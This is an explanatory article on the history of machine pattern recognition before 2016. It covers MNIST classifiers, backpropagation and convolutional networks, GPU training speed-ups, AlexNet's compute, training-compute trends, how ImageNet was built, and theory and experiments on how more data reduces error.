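# Pattern recognition on large datasets and the growth of computing power before 2016

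## How a program learns to recognise patterns

Pattern recognition is the assignment of an input, such as an image, a sound or a text, to a category or a description. Reading a postcode, transcribing a phone call and naming the animal in a photograph are examples. In the 1980s computers could read little more than isolated digits. By 2016 they could label photographs and transcribe speech, and a program had beaten a champion at the board game Go. Over the same period, processors became faster, collections of examples grew and learning algorithms improved. There is still disagreement about how far success at recognition is evidence about cognition in general, and especially about human-level machine cognition, meaning a machine's ability to do the range of intellectual tasks people do, about as well as people do.

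A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of categories. The usual teaching example is recognising handwritten digits, because the pictures are small and there are only ten possible answers.

### Why hand-written rules fail

A programmer might define a handwritten 9 as a loop with a vertical stroke below it on the right. But some people leave the loop open, curl the tail or slant the whole digit, and a hurried 4 with a closed top also fits this rule. Michael Nielsen uses the rule in the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* of his 2015 textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, and observes that every attempt to make it precise runs into too many exceptions and special cases.

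*Introduction and Examples*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, contrasts recognising faces with identifying flowering plants. Botanists can write down the rules by which they identify a species, but nobody can state the rules by which they recognise a particular face. People learn to recognise faces from examples, without putting the skill into words.

For decades engineers designed features by hand, that is, measurements computed from the raw input, and let a general-purpose classifier learn how much weight to give each one. In *Deep Learning Comes of Age*, a 2013 news article in Communications of the ACM, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto gave the example that a red object is more likely to be a car than a refrigerator. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) argued in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that this approach makes accuracy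 depend mostly on the designer's skill in choosing features, and that the designer has to start again with every new problem.

### Learning weights from examples

A program can instead find the rule itself. LeCun and colleagues assembled the MNIST dataset for this purpose, with 60,000 labelled digits to learn from (the training set) and 10,000 others for scoring (the test set). Each digit is a grey-scale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high, which the program receives as a list of 784 numbers that can range from 0 (white) to 1 (black).

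A linear classifier multiplies each of the 784 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. It does so ten times, with a separate set of weights for each digit:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The program chooses the digit with the highest score. Each of the ten digits has 784 weights and one bias, which makes 7,850 adjustable numbers in total. The weights for "3" are positive where ink is evidence for a 3 and negative where it is evidence against.

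Training starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them. Counting mistakes is no help here, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the count where it was and so gives no hint which way to go. A smooth cost does give a hint. The common choice is C = ½(a − y)², where a is the output and y the desired output, 1 for the right digit and 0 for the other nine. The slope of C with respect to a weight is (a − y)x, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step downhill:

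new w = old w − η(a − y)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, a unit with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of 2 gives an output of 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 when the input x is 1. If the desired output is 0, the error is 4, and with η = 0.15 the weight falls by 0.15 × 4 × 1 = 0.6, to 1.4. The bias falls by the same amount, so the same input now gives 2.8. If the pixel had been white (x = 0), its weight would not have changed, because it would have contributed nothing to the error.

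To train their best-known network, LeCun and colleagues repeated this correction twenty times for each of the 60,000 digits, making 1.2 million rounds of corrections in all. They reduced the learning rate as they went.

The linear classifier misclassified 12% of the test digits. Straightening slanted digits beforehand reduced the error to 8.4%, so a little design by hand still helped.

### Layers and backpropagation

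A linear classifier weighs each pixel separately, so ink at a given spot counts the same whatever surrounds it. It therefore can't take account of relations among pixels, such as those that form a loop. A neural network can, because it has one or more hidden layers between input and output. Each hidden unit computes its own weighted sum, applies a non-linear function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. Without the non-linear function, the network would be equivalent to a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

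The choice of function turned out to matter a good deal. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s and 1960s, outputs 1 if its sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A small change to a weight can flip that output and disrupt the answers on every other image. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), smooths the perceptron's step from 0 to 1 into a slope, so small changes in weights produce small changes in output.

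The smooth sigmoid function can slow learning, as Chiasson shows in *Chapter 3 of Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides on Nielsen's book, using the same starting values as above. The sum is again 4, and σ(4) = 0.982, where the desired output is 0. The update now includes the slope of the sigmoid, which is only about 0.018 at that point. The weight therefore moves by 0.15 × 0.982 × 0.018, or roughly 0.003, although the output is almost as wrong as it can be.

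Hidden units raise a further difficulty, since nobody has told them what their output should have been. Backpropagation supplies the missing number:

1. Run the input forward through the network and keep every unit's output.
2. At each output unit, multiply the error (a − y) by the slope of the sigmoid there.
3. For each hidden unit, take those results, multiply each by the weight that connects the two units, add them up, and multiply by the slope of the hidden unit's own sigmoid.
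4. Use the result in place of (a − y) in the update rule above, and repeat for the layer below.

One backward sweep gives the slope of the error for every weight. The naive method of nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take about 238,500 runs per example for a network with 300 hidden units on MNIST.

The mathematics of backpropagation appeared in control theory in the early 1960s, and David Rumelhart and colleagues popularised it for neural networks in 1986. Critics had warned that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights improves the result although much better weights exist elsewhere. This was rarely a problem in practice, though LeCun and colleagues admitted that they had no proper theory of why.

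### The convolutional filter

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every input, and the layer takes no account of how the pixels are arranged in the image. Such a network would learn just as well if the pixels of all 70,000 digits were scrambled in the same way, which suggests that the arrangement holds useful information the network does not use.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image. The filter might be a 5 by 5 grid of weights that moves one pixel at a time and computes a weighted sum at each position. On a 28 by 28 image, it fits in 24 positions across and 24 down, so it produces 576 outputs using only 25 weights and a bias, or 26 numbers. A fully connected layer with 576 outputs needs 784 weights and a bias for each output, or 452,160 numbers.

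The saving assumes that a detector for, say, a vertical edge is as useful in one corner of an image as in another. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, the pattern of outputs moves with it. A real network has several filters side by side, each for a different local feature. As *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* explains, a pooling layer then condenses each 2 by 2 block of outputs into one number, because only the rough position of a feature matters. Later layers combine edges into corners and corners into larger shapes.

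LeCun and colleagues ran many kinds of classifier on the same 10,000 test digits. The counts for the two fully connected networks here follow from the sizes of their layers.

| Classifier | Adjustable numbers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7,850 | 12% |
| One hidden layer of 300 units | about 238,500 | 4.7% |
| Two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units | about 266,600 | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | about 2,600 | 1.7% |
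| LeNet-5, a larger convolutional network | about 60,000 | 0.95% |

LeNet-1 has a third as many adjustable numbers as the linear classifier and makes a seventh as many errors. However, it needs about 100,000 multiplications and additions per digit, compared with fewer than 8,000 for the linear classifier.

The convolutional networks in the table performed best because people had built a fact about images into them, so the results don't show that learning beats human knowledge. LeCun and colleagues wrote that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task.

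### Overfitting and the test set

A program with enough adjustable numbers can get its training examples right by relying on accidental regularities in them, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto call overfitting. If most of the 7s in a small collection happened to sit left of centre, the program would count ink on the left as evidence for a 7. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish that regularity from a real one.

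Hence the separate test set. LeNet-5 reached an error of 0.35% on its training digits and 0.95% on the test digits, and only the second figure predicts how it would do on new mail. LeCun and colleagues summarised earlier theory and experiments in a rule of thumb:

test error − training error ≈ k(h/P)^α

Here P is the number of training examples, h the capacity of the classifier (roughly, how complex a rule it can represent), k a constant, and α a number between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap. The researchers also created more data by shifting, squeezing and slanting the training digits. Adding 540,000 of these distorted copies reduced the test error from 0.95% to 0.8%.

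LeCun and colleagues found that a network with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better than one with 300. According to the textbook account, the larger network should have overfitted, because it had nearly 800,000 adjustable numbers, far more than there were training digits. They guessed that training itself limits capacity, because the weights start small, where a sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the network only gradually becomes able to represent anything complicated. They called for better theory and more evidence.

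A low test error is also informative mainly about data similar to the test set. The American standards institute NIST, which collected the digits, had intended the neat handwriting of Census Bureau employees for training and the messier handwriting of high-school students for testing. LeCun and colleagues considered this a poor basis for conclusions, so they mixed the two groups and put different student writers into the training and test sets. The 0.95% error is therefore an estimate for new writers from the same two groups, and gives little indication of how well the program would read French sevens or digits on a crumpled parcel.

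### Computing power, data and algorithms

LeCun and colleagues credited the advances of the preceding decade to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and learning techniques that could use both. Bishop (2012) named the same three factors and emphasised the abundance of data most. In Communications of the ACM, Hinton attributed the disappointing results of multilayer networks in the 1980s to shortcomings in the same three areas. Computers were too slow, there were too few labelled examples, and nobody had a good way to set the initial weights.

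These judgements come from people who were there, and they agree, but none of them measured how much each factor contributed. It is not obvious how to measure this, because the factors overlap. The distorted digits count as data but were made by an algorithm, and convolution is an algorithm that helps partly by reducing the number of examples needed.

### A short chronology

Early character readers in the 1950s compared each shape with stored templates. Perceptrons date from the same period. Researchers used gradient methods from the late 1950s on, but almost only for linear systems.

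From the 1970s to the 2000s statistical methods dominated. They included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which look up the most similar stored examples, hidden Markov models for speech, and in the 1990s support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Backpropagation revived neural networks in the second half of the 1980s, and Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks at Bell Laboratories at the end of that decade. Convolutional networks did not displace the other methods, and the MNIST results suggest one reason, which is that their advantage was small. In 1998 the best support vector machine had an error rate of 0.8%, against 0.7% for the best combination of convolutional networks.

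Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers so that they learn their own features, grew rapidly from about 2006. Hinton, LeCun and others first trained each layer on unlabelled data, then trained the whole network with backpropagation. John Platt of Microsoft Research told Communications of the ACM that the systems would get lost if they started from purely random weights. But the network that won the ImageNet photograph contest in 2012 learned from labelled pictures alone. It was a much larger version of the convolutional networks LeCun had built in the 1980s, and it ran on graphics chips. By 2015 a program in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* misread only 33 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, several of which are hard for a person to read too.

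### From recognition to cognition

A perceptron with two inputs, a weight of −2 on each and a bias of 3 outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. This makes it a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND gates. Networks of perceptrons can therefore carry out any computation, including whatever computation thinking may consist of. But as Nielsen points out, the same is true of an ordinary computer. What a network can do in practice depends on whether training can find the right weights with an obtainable amount of data and hardware.

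The hopeful view is that recognition was a first case of something general. Layers, gradients and examples worked on digits, then on speech and photographs, with less design by hand each time, and nothing obvious marks the place where this must stop. Nielsen gave his book an appendix on the larger question, *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*

Pattern recognition may be easier to learn than other tasks, because right answers are plentiful. People chose MNIST's ten categories, labelled its digits and decided what kind of pattern the program would look for. According to Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning*, people make that last choice even for machines that supposedly teach themselves. Tasks such as planning a journey or judging an excuse do not come with 60,000 labelled examples, as MNIST does. Even for recognition, Platt said that nobody knew how much data it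 would take to reach human performance.

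## Measurements of computing power and data supply

Computing power and data have natural units, but better algorithms, the third factor that LeCun, Bishop and Hinton all named, do not. Computer scientists count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one addition or one multiplication is one FLOP, and rate a machine by the number it performs each second (FLOP/s). They count data in words or labelled images. Both are counts of what researchers put in. A rising count is not by itself evidence of progress, because a network that learns nothing uses as many FLOP as one of the same size that learns well.

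### Moore's law and the price of a calculation

Moore's law goes back to a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. The usual version is that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years, a 32-fold increase in a decade. Extra transistors make a program faster only if the program can use them, so the law differs from the claim that computing speed doubles, which is how many people shorten it.

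The economist William Nordhaus measured computing power by its price. His series begins with hand calculation in the nineteenth century and continues through mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Moore's law concerns transistor counts, so it can't be used to compare human clerks with machines, but price can. Price also more closely reflects the limit on a research group, which is how much arithmetic its budget will buy.

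In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) gave a rule of thumb that raw computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, or doubles every 12 to 18 months. They gave no source. Over thirty years, growth at these rates would multiply computing power per euro by between a million and a billion.

### Clock speeds and parallel chips

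For decades a program ran faster on each new processor without anyone rewriting it, because the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, kept rising. Around 2005 clock speeds largely stopped rising. Faster switching uses more power and gives off more heat, and processors had reached the limit of how much heat they could shed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, noted that most of the growth in processing power now came from putting several processor cores together. A program that does one thing at a time uses only one core, so adding more does not speed it up.

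Some learning methods are easy to divide among cores because each core can process a share of the training examples and a central program can add up the results. Gradient descent is harder to divide because each correction starts from the weights that the previous one produced. In the smallest test that Raina and colleagues ran, a second core reduced the time from 563 seconds to 497, or by only 12%. They concluded that the work had to be split within each correction.

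### Why neural networks suit GPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many identical calculations at once. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, where different parts of the chip can draw different areas of the screen simultaneously. The card that Raina and colleagues used, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 240 small cores. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than an ordinary processor (CPU), which uses many of its transistors for storing data it may need soon and controlling which instructions run next. The GPU's design helps only when a task repeats the same arithmetic many times.

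Computing a layer of a neural network is this kind of job. In the MNIST network with 300 hidden units, each hidden unit needs a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and none of these sums depends on the others. A batch of 100 digits gives 30,000 independent sums, more than enough for 240 cores. Together they are one matrix multiplication, for which chip makers supply highly tuned programs. The backward sweep of backpropagation consists of similar sums. Convolution also suits a GPU, since it applies one small filter at hundreds of positions.

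The main difficulty is getting data to the graphics card, which has its own memory. Copying numbers there from the computer's main memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and transferred the examples in large blocks.

GPUs were also hard to program. Until 2007, programmers had to express a calculation as a series of graphics operations, and a few researchers who ran neural networks this way in 2005 saw only modest gains in speed. Nvidia's CUDA platform then let people program GPUs in a language similar to C, but few people wanted it at first. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

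### Timing the same training on different hardware

Raina and colleagues timed how long one computer took to train a restricted Boltzmann machine on one million examples, with and without its graphics card. This kind of network has one layer of hidden units and learns from unlabelled data.

| Input units × hidden units | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 |
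| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

The largest network took 35 hours on the CPU and 29 minutes on the GPU. The GPU's advantage grows with the size of the network because larger matrices keep more of its cores busy. When the researchers connected each hidden unit to only a small patch of the image, the matrices shrank and the speed-up fell to about 10 times.

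These are fair comparisons, since the CPU ran a well-tuned mathematics library. Other figures from the same work need more care. A GPU carried out a convolution more than 100 times faster than plain C code and the general-purpose package Matlab. For sparse coding, a method that describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, the speed-up was 5 to 15 times, but the researchers had also written a new algorithm for that test, so the figure reflects both hardware and software. Understanding AI puts the gain from GPUs in training AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet photograph contest in 2012, at hundreds of times, well above any gain in the tuned comparisons.

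Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, tried the same type of card on MNIST. They trained plain fully connected networks with ordinary backpropagation and applied new distortions to the training digits before every pass. The training routines ran 40 times faster on the GPU. Their best network, which had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. At a fortieth of the speed, the same run would have taken about six months.

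Cireşan and colleagues wrote that progress in hardware may be more important than advances in algorithms and software. Their results support a weaker claim. Their networks could get below 1% error in under two hours, so the remaining 112 hours of the best run removed fewer than 65 mistakes. A network with a single hidden layer of 800 units had already reached 0.70% error in 2003, before CUDA existed. The distortions also mattered a great deal, as the researchers explained, because they kept a network with 12 million weights from overfitting. A year later, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described the group's GPU version of convolutional networks and its tests on small photographs and toy objects as well as digits.

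### The Google cat network and its GPU successor

Google used a very large number of ordinary processors. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 cores. The training set consisted of 10 million unlabelled still images, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

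The network was an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input. It converts an image into the outputs of its hidden units, reconstructs the image from those outputs, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. A penalty keeps most of the hidden units inactive for each image, which makes each unit more likely to respond to something specific. One copy of the network was too big for a single machine, so the team spread it over 169 machines. Five copies trained at once on different fifths of the data and exchanged weight adjustments through shared servers, without waiting for one another.

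After training the network, the researchers used labelled pictures to search for a unit that responded more strongly to cat faces than to other things. The best one separated cats from other pictures with 74.8% accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8%. Testing many units and keeping the best raises the score partly by luck, but apparently not by much, since the best unit in the same network before training scored only 66.0%.

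Le and colleagues also gave rival methods the same 1,000 machines for three days. Two conventional autoencoders and K-means, a method that sorts images into clusters, scored between 67.5% and 68.5% on cats. With the same computing power, the new network therefore beat guessing by ten points, while the other methods beat it by about three. The comparison probably favours the new network somewhat, because its inventors tuned the rivals themselves and shrank the images for K-means to 40 by 40 pixels.

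The same design then learned to sort labelled ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% correctly, up from the previous best of 9.3%. Without the training on unlabelled images that had made the network famous, it classified 13.6% correctly, so about two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on that training.

Few laboratories had 1,000 machines available. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) set out to reach the same scale with parts anyone could buy. They trained a billion-weight network of the same general design in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GPUs. On 16 machines, they trained a network with more than 11 billion weights.

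Communication between machines was the main difficulty. A GPU could compute its corrections for an image in milliseconds, but copying 250 million weights to another machine over an ordinary network cable took at least eight seconds. The team installed much faster connections and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so it only had to send the values that neighbouring GPUs needed.

The researchers' first program ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then altered the network slightly, so that groups of units took their input from the same patch of the image. This turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplication, and the main routines then ran at between 700 and 890 billion FLOP/s on the same cards, a gain that counting the cards alone would not capture.

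Coates and colleagues used 12 GPUs where Google had used 16,000 cores, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. This comparison is better evidence of who could afford such an experiment than of the chips' relative speed. The two runs did not do identical work, because Coates and colleagues trained their network one layer at a time, whereas Google trained all the layers together. Many of Google's cores also did no arithmetic, because the team had assigned them to reading or sending data.

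### How much computing AlexNet needed

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet in enough detail for a reader to work out its training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train it.

The second layer, for example, has 186,624 outputs. Each is a weighted sum over a filter of 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 numbers, so the layer needs about 224 million multiplications for one image. The same calculation for all eight layers gives about 724 million, of which 92% are in the five convolutional layers. Every multiplication comes with an addition, which doubles the count. The backward sweep costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it needs slopes for the weights as well as for the units, and this triples it. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times:

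724 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Krizhevsky and colleagues used two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each with a theoretical peak of about 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs run below the peak, so if the cards averaged 30% of it, together they would have performed about 0.95 trillion FLOP/s and finished training in 5.7 days. They reported that training took five to six days.

The agreement depends on the assumption that the hardware ran at 30% of its peak speed. This is reasonable, since the first program of Coates and colleagues also reached about 30% of their cards' peak. At 60%, the estimated time would have been about three days. The reported time therefore confirms the FLOP count only to within a factor of about two.

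A workstation of the late 1980s might have managed a million operations a second. At that speed, the same training would have taken 4.7 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 15,000 years. The speed is a rough estimate, but even a machine ten times faster would have needed 1,500 years, so the people who gave up on deep networks at the time could not have run the experiment that would have changed their minds.

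Moore's law alone does not explain the increase in speed. If speed had doubled every two years from 1988 to 2012, it would have risen about 4,000-fold, and Krizhevsky and colleagues' training run would still have taken more than three and a half years. The rest of the gain came from using two GPUs with hundreds of cores each. Even so, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the time they were willing to wait mainly limited the size of their network. They expected better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

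### Training compute from 1952 to 2022

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated training compute for 123 milestone systems and fitted a trend to each era.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

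Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law. Researchers seem to have used whatever compute current machines could provide, and more as the machines improved. After 2010, training compute grew much faster than chips improved. Between 2010 and 2016, the fitted trend rises from 6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a factor of 5,000, while doubling every two years would have given a factor of 8. Even if moving from CPUs to GPUs supplied another factor of 70, the highest speedup that Raina and colleagues measured, the remaining factor of about nine must have come from buying more chips or running them for longer.

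The large-scale trend begins with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, two to three orders of magnitude above other systems of the time, presumably because large companies were now funding these systems. The trend's slower doubling may be noise, because it is based on only 16 systems.

The doubling times depend heavily on which systems are included. An earlier analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI used 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Over six years, computing power would grow by a factor of more than two million at that rate, but by a factor of about 6,000 if it doubled every 5.7 months. Another analyst, Lyzhov, found that growth almost stalled between 2018 and 2020, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues think that both analyses mixed regular and large-scale systems in a single trend. But they drew the line between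 the two groups by intuition, justified it with a statistical test afterwards, and say they are not confident in it.

The change of pace around 2010 is better supported. The result hardly changes whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012, and the ranges for the earlier and later doubling times do not overlap. The exact figure for the earlier period is much less certain because it is based on only 19 systems in 58 years, about one every three years. Sevilla and colleagues round it to 20 months in one place and 18 in another.

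### From a million words to a trillion

Text datasets grew by an even larger factor than photograph datasets. The Brown Corpus, compiled at Brown University in the 1960s, contains one million words of English, and later editions included hand-corrected part-of-speech labels. Collections about a hundred times larger followed. In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from a trillion words of web pages.

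In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira acknowledged that the web corpus was in some ways a step backwards. Its pages were unfiltered and full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had labelled the parts of speech. The researchers argued that a millionfold increase in size outweighed these flaws, because a corpus that large captures even very rare uses of language. They wrote that it could supply a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model ...". By their account, the supply of data had outgrown anyone's ability to use it.

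### How ImageNet was built

A person has to label what a photograph shows, whereas some text tasks, such as guessing the next word, need no labeling because the text already contains the answers. Fei-Fei Li learned how slow labeling photographs is as a doctoral student at Caltech, where she built Caltech-101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories. She found candidate images with Google's image search and checked them herself over a few months.

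At Princeton in 2007, Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet, a far larger project than her earlier ones. She wanted the dataset to cover as many kinds of object as a person can recognise, which the vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated at about 30,000. She took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. She removed the verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 things that can be photographed.

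Her team then collected candidate images by typing each category's name into several search engines, in more than one language. Search results are unreliable, so people had to check every picture. They only had to confirm that the picture matched the category, which is quicker and takes less expertise than naming the object.

The original plan for ImageNet was to collect 10,000 images in each of 40,000 categories, or 400 million images. Having three people check each image, at a combined rate of two images a second, would take 19 years without a break. When Fei-Fei Li and her graduate student Jia Deng considered hiring Princeton undergraduates, they estimated that the work would take more than 18 years.

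Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, solved the problem. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate images. They kept roughly one in eleven, or 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and three people checked each image. Understanding AI credits Mechanical Turk with reducing the time needed from 18 years to two. Part of the saving probably came from a smaller goal, because the finished collection had less than 4% of the images originally planned.

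The average category has about 650 images, compared with about 90 in Caltech-101. Some categories have thousands of images and some have fewer than ten. For an annual contest, Li's team chose 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images. In the format used for AlexNet, these images contain about 236 billion numbers, roughly 5,000 times as many as the MNIST training digits. Later researchers estimated that more than 6% of the labels in the contest's validation set, which teams used to check their programs, are wrong.

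For two years this supply of data made little difference. The 2010 winner, a support vector machine with hand-designed features, trained for four days on three eight-core machines. Li called it only a slight improvement on existing work. Another support vector machine won in 2011 with barely better results, and fewer teams took part. Li wondered whether the critics had been right that the dataset was too much for the algorithms of the day. AlexNet won in 2012 with a training set of about the same size.

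## Theory and experiments on the effect of more data

The ImageNet contests showed that the value of extra examples depends on the program that learns from them. Researchers study this with learning curves, which plot test error or accuracy against the amount of training data. Mathematicians had worked out some properties of these curves long before anyone had enough data to plot them up to large training sets.

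### What unlimited data can guarantee

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analysed the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the most similar stored example. They compared its error with the Bayes error, R*, the lowest error any classifier could reach. R* is above zero whenever the same input can belong to two categories. For example, the same scrawl may be a 4 from one writer and a 9 from another, and no program can get both right from the picture alone.

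Cover and Hart proved that, with two categories and unlimited examples, the error R of the nearest-neighbour rule lies within these limits:

R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Suppose the less likely of two labels has probability r for a given input. The best classifier picks the likelier label and is wrong with probability r. With unlimited data, the nearest stored example is almost identical to the new input, so its label is an independent draw with the same probabilities. The two labels therefore differ with probability 2r(1 − r). Averaged over all inputs, this is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the average of r, because the average of r² is never smaller than the square of the average r.

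If the Bayes error is 5%, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong at most 9.5% of the time. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, wrote that the result shows the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite set of samples. The original proof required some conditions on the data's distribution. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that hold for every distribution.

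So a program that only stores examples and looks them up can get within a factor of two of the lowest possible error rate, but the theorem guarantees this only with unlimited examples. Halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about four times as many examples in a plane and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the multiple is a number with more than 200 digits. Lookup works far better on real handwritten digits than this suggests, because most combinations of 784 pixels look like static and nobody writes them, but the theorem gives no way to calculate how much better.

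R* also depends on the program's input. If the program receives only two words of each sentence, R* is the lowest error possible from those two words, and adding more sentences to the data will not reduce it.

### Three sources of error

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, who studied learning from very large datasets in the late 2000s, split a classifier's error above the Bayes error into three parts:

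excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the program can represent only some rules, and the best of these may still be poor. Most of the linear classifier's 12% error on MNIST was probably of this kind. Estimation error arises because the program chooses a rule using a limited number of examples. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best fit to those examples.

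More data directly reduces only the estimation error. It can indirectly reduce approximation error, since someone with more examples can use a more flexible program without overfitting. It can also increase optimisation error, because when computing time is fixed, each additional example leaves less time for the others.

Classical learning theory mostly dealt with estimation error, the gap between the error of the rule a program selects and the error of the best rule available to it. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, bounded this gap using Vapnik and Chervonenkis's inequalities. The bounds hold for any distribution of the data, so they must allow for the worst case. They shrink roughly as √(h/P), where h is the capacity of the classifier and P is the number of examples.

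For a linear classifier that separates one digit from the other nine, h is 785. With 60,000 training digits, √(785/60,000) is about 0.11, so test error could exceed training error by 11 percentage points, even before including the constants and logarithms in the full formulas. LeCun and colleagues found that a network with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better than a smaller one. The larger network has about 800,000 weights. Using that number as a rough stand-in for capacity gives √(800,000/60,000), which is about 3.7, or 370 percentage points. This limit is uninformative because test error can never exceed training error by more than 100 points.

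Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that tightening the formulas would not be enough. They gave training photographs random labels and found that standard convolutional networks could learn them perfectly. Such a network can only guess on new photographs, because the random labels had nothing to do with the images. The same network does well on new photographs when it is trained on the true labels. Its capacity and the number of examples are the same in both cases, so a formula that contains only those two quantities can't explain the difference. People therefore had to run experiments to find out how more data would affect a real task.

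### Banko and Brill's billion words

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before working on new algorithms or better features, they tested how existing algorithms performed with much more text. They published the results in 2001.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill hid every "then" and "than" in a text and had a program choose the right word for each gap. They did the same for nine other pairs of words that writers often confuse: accept and except, affect and effect, among and between, its and it's, peace and piece, principal and principle, their and there, weather and whether, and your and you're. Nobody had to label the examples by hand, because well-edited text already contains the right answers.

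The full training set had a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts, literature and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before. The researchers also made smaller training sets, drawing sentences from all the sources in proportion, so that a small set would not consist mainly of one kind of writing. They tested every program on a million words of the Wall Street Journal and kept that newspaper out of the training data.

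They compared four learners. A memory-based learner counted which word of the pair had appeared most often between the same two neighbouring words. If that combination was not in the training data, it used only the word before, then only the word after, and finally chose whichever word of the pair was more common overall. Naive Bayes combined the evidence from each nearby word as if the words were independent. The perceptron adjusted its weights by addition after each mistake, and a similar method called winnow adjusted them by multiplication.

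Average accuracy over the ten pairs rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. None of the learners was close to levelling off at a million words, the size most researchers in the field were using.

*Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper by Banko and Brill, showed how easy it was to miss the steady gain from more data. They first trained winnow on portions of the million-word Brown Corpus and plotted its accuracy on an ordinary scale. The curve appears to flatten out, as it had at about the same size in earlier studies of parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. But a steady gain per tenfold increase in data always looks like this on an ordinary scale. If going from 100,000 words to a million brings a certain improvement, the next improvement of that size comes at 10 million, far beyond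 the edge of the graph.

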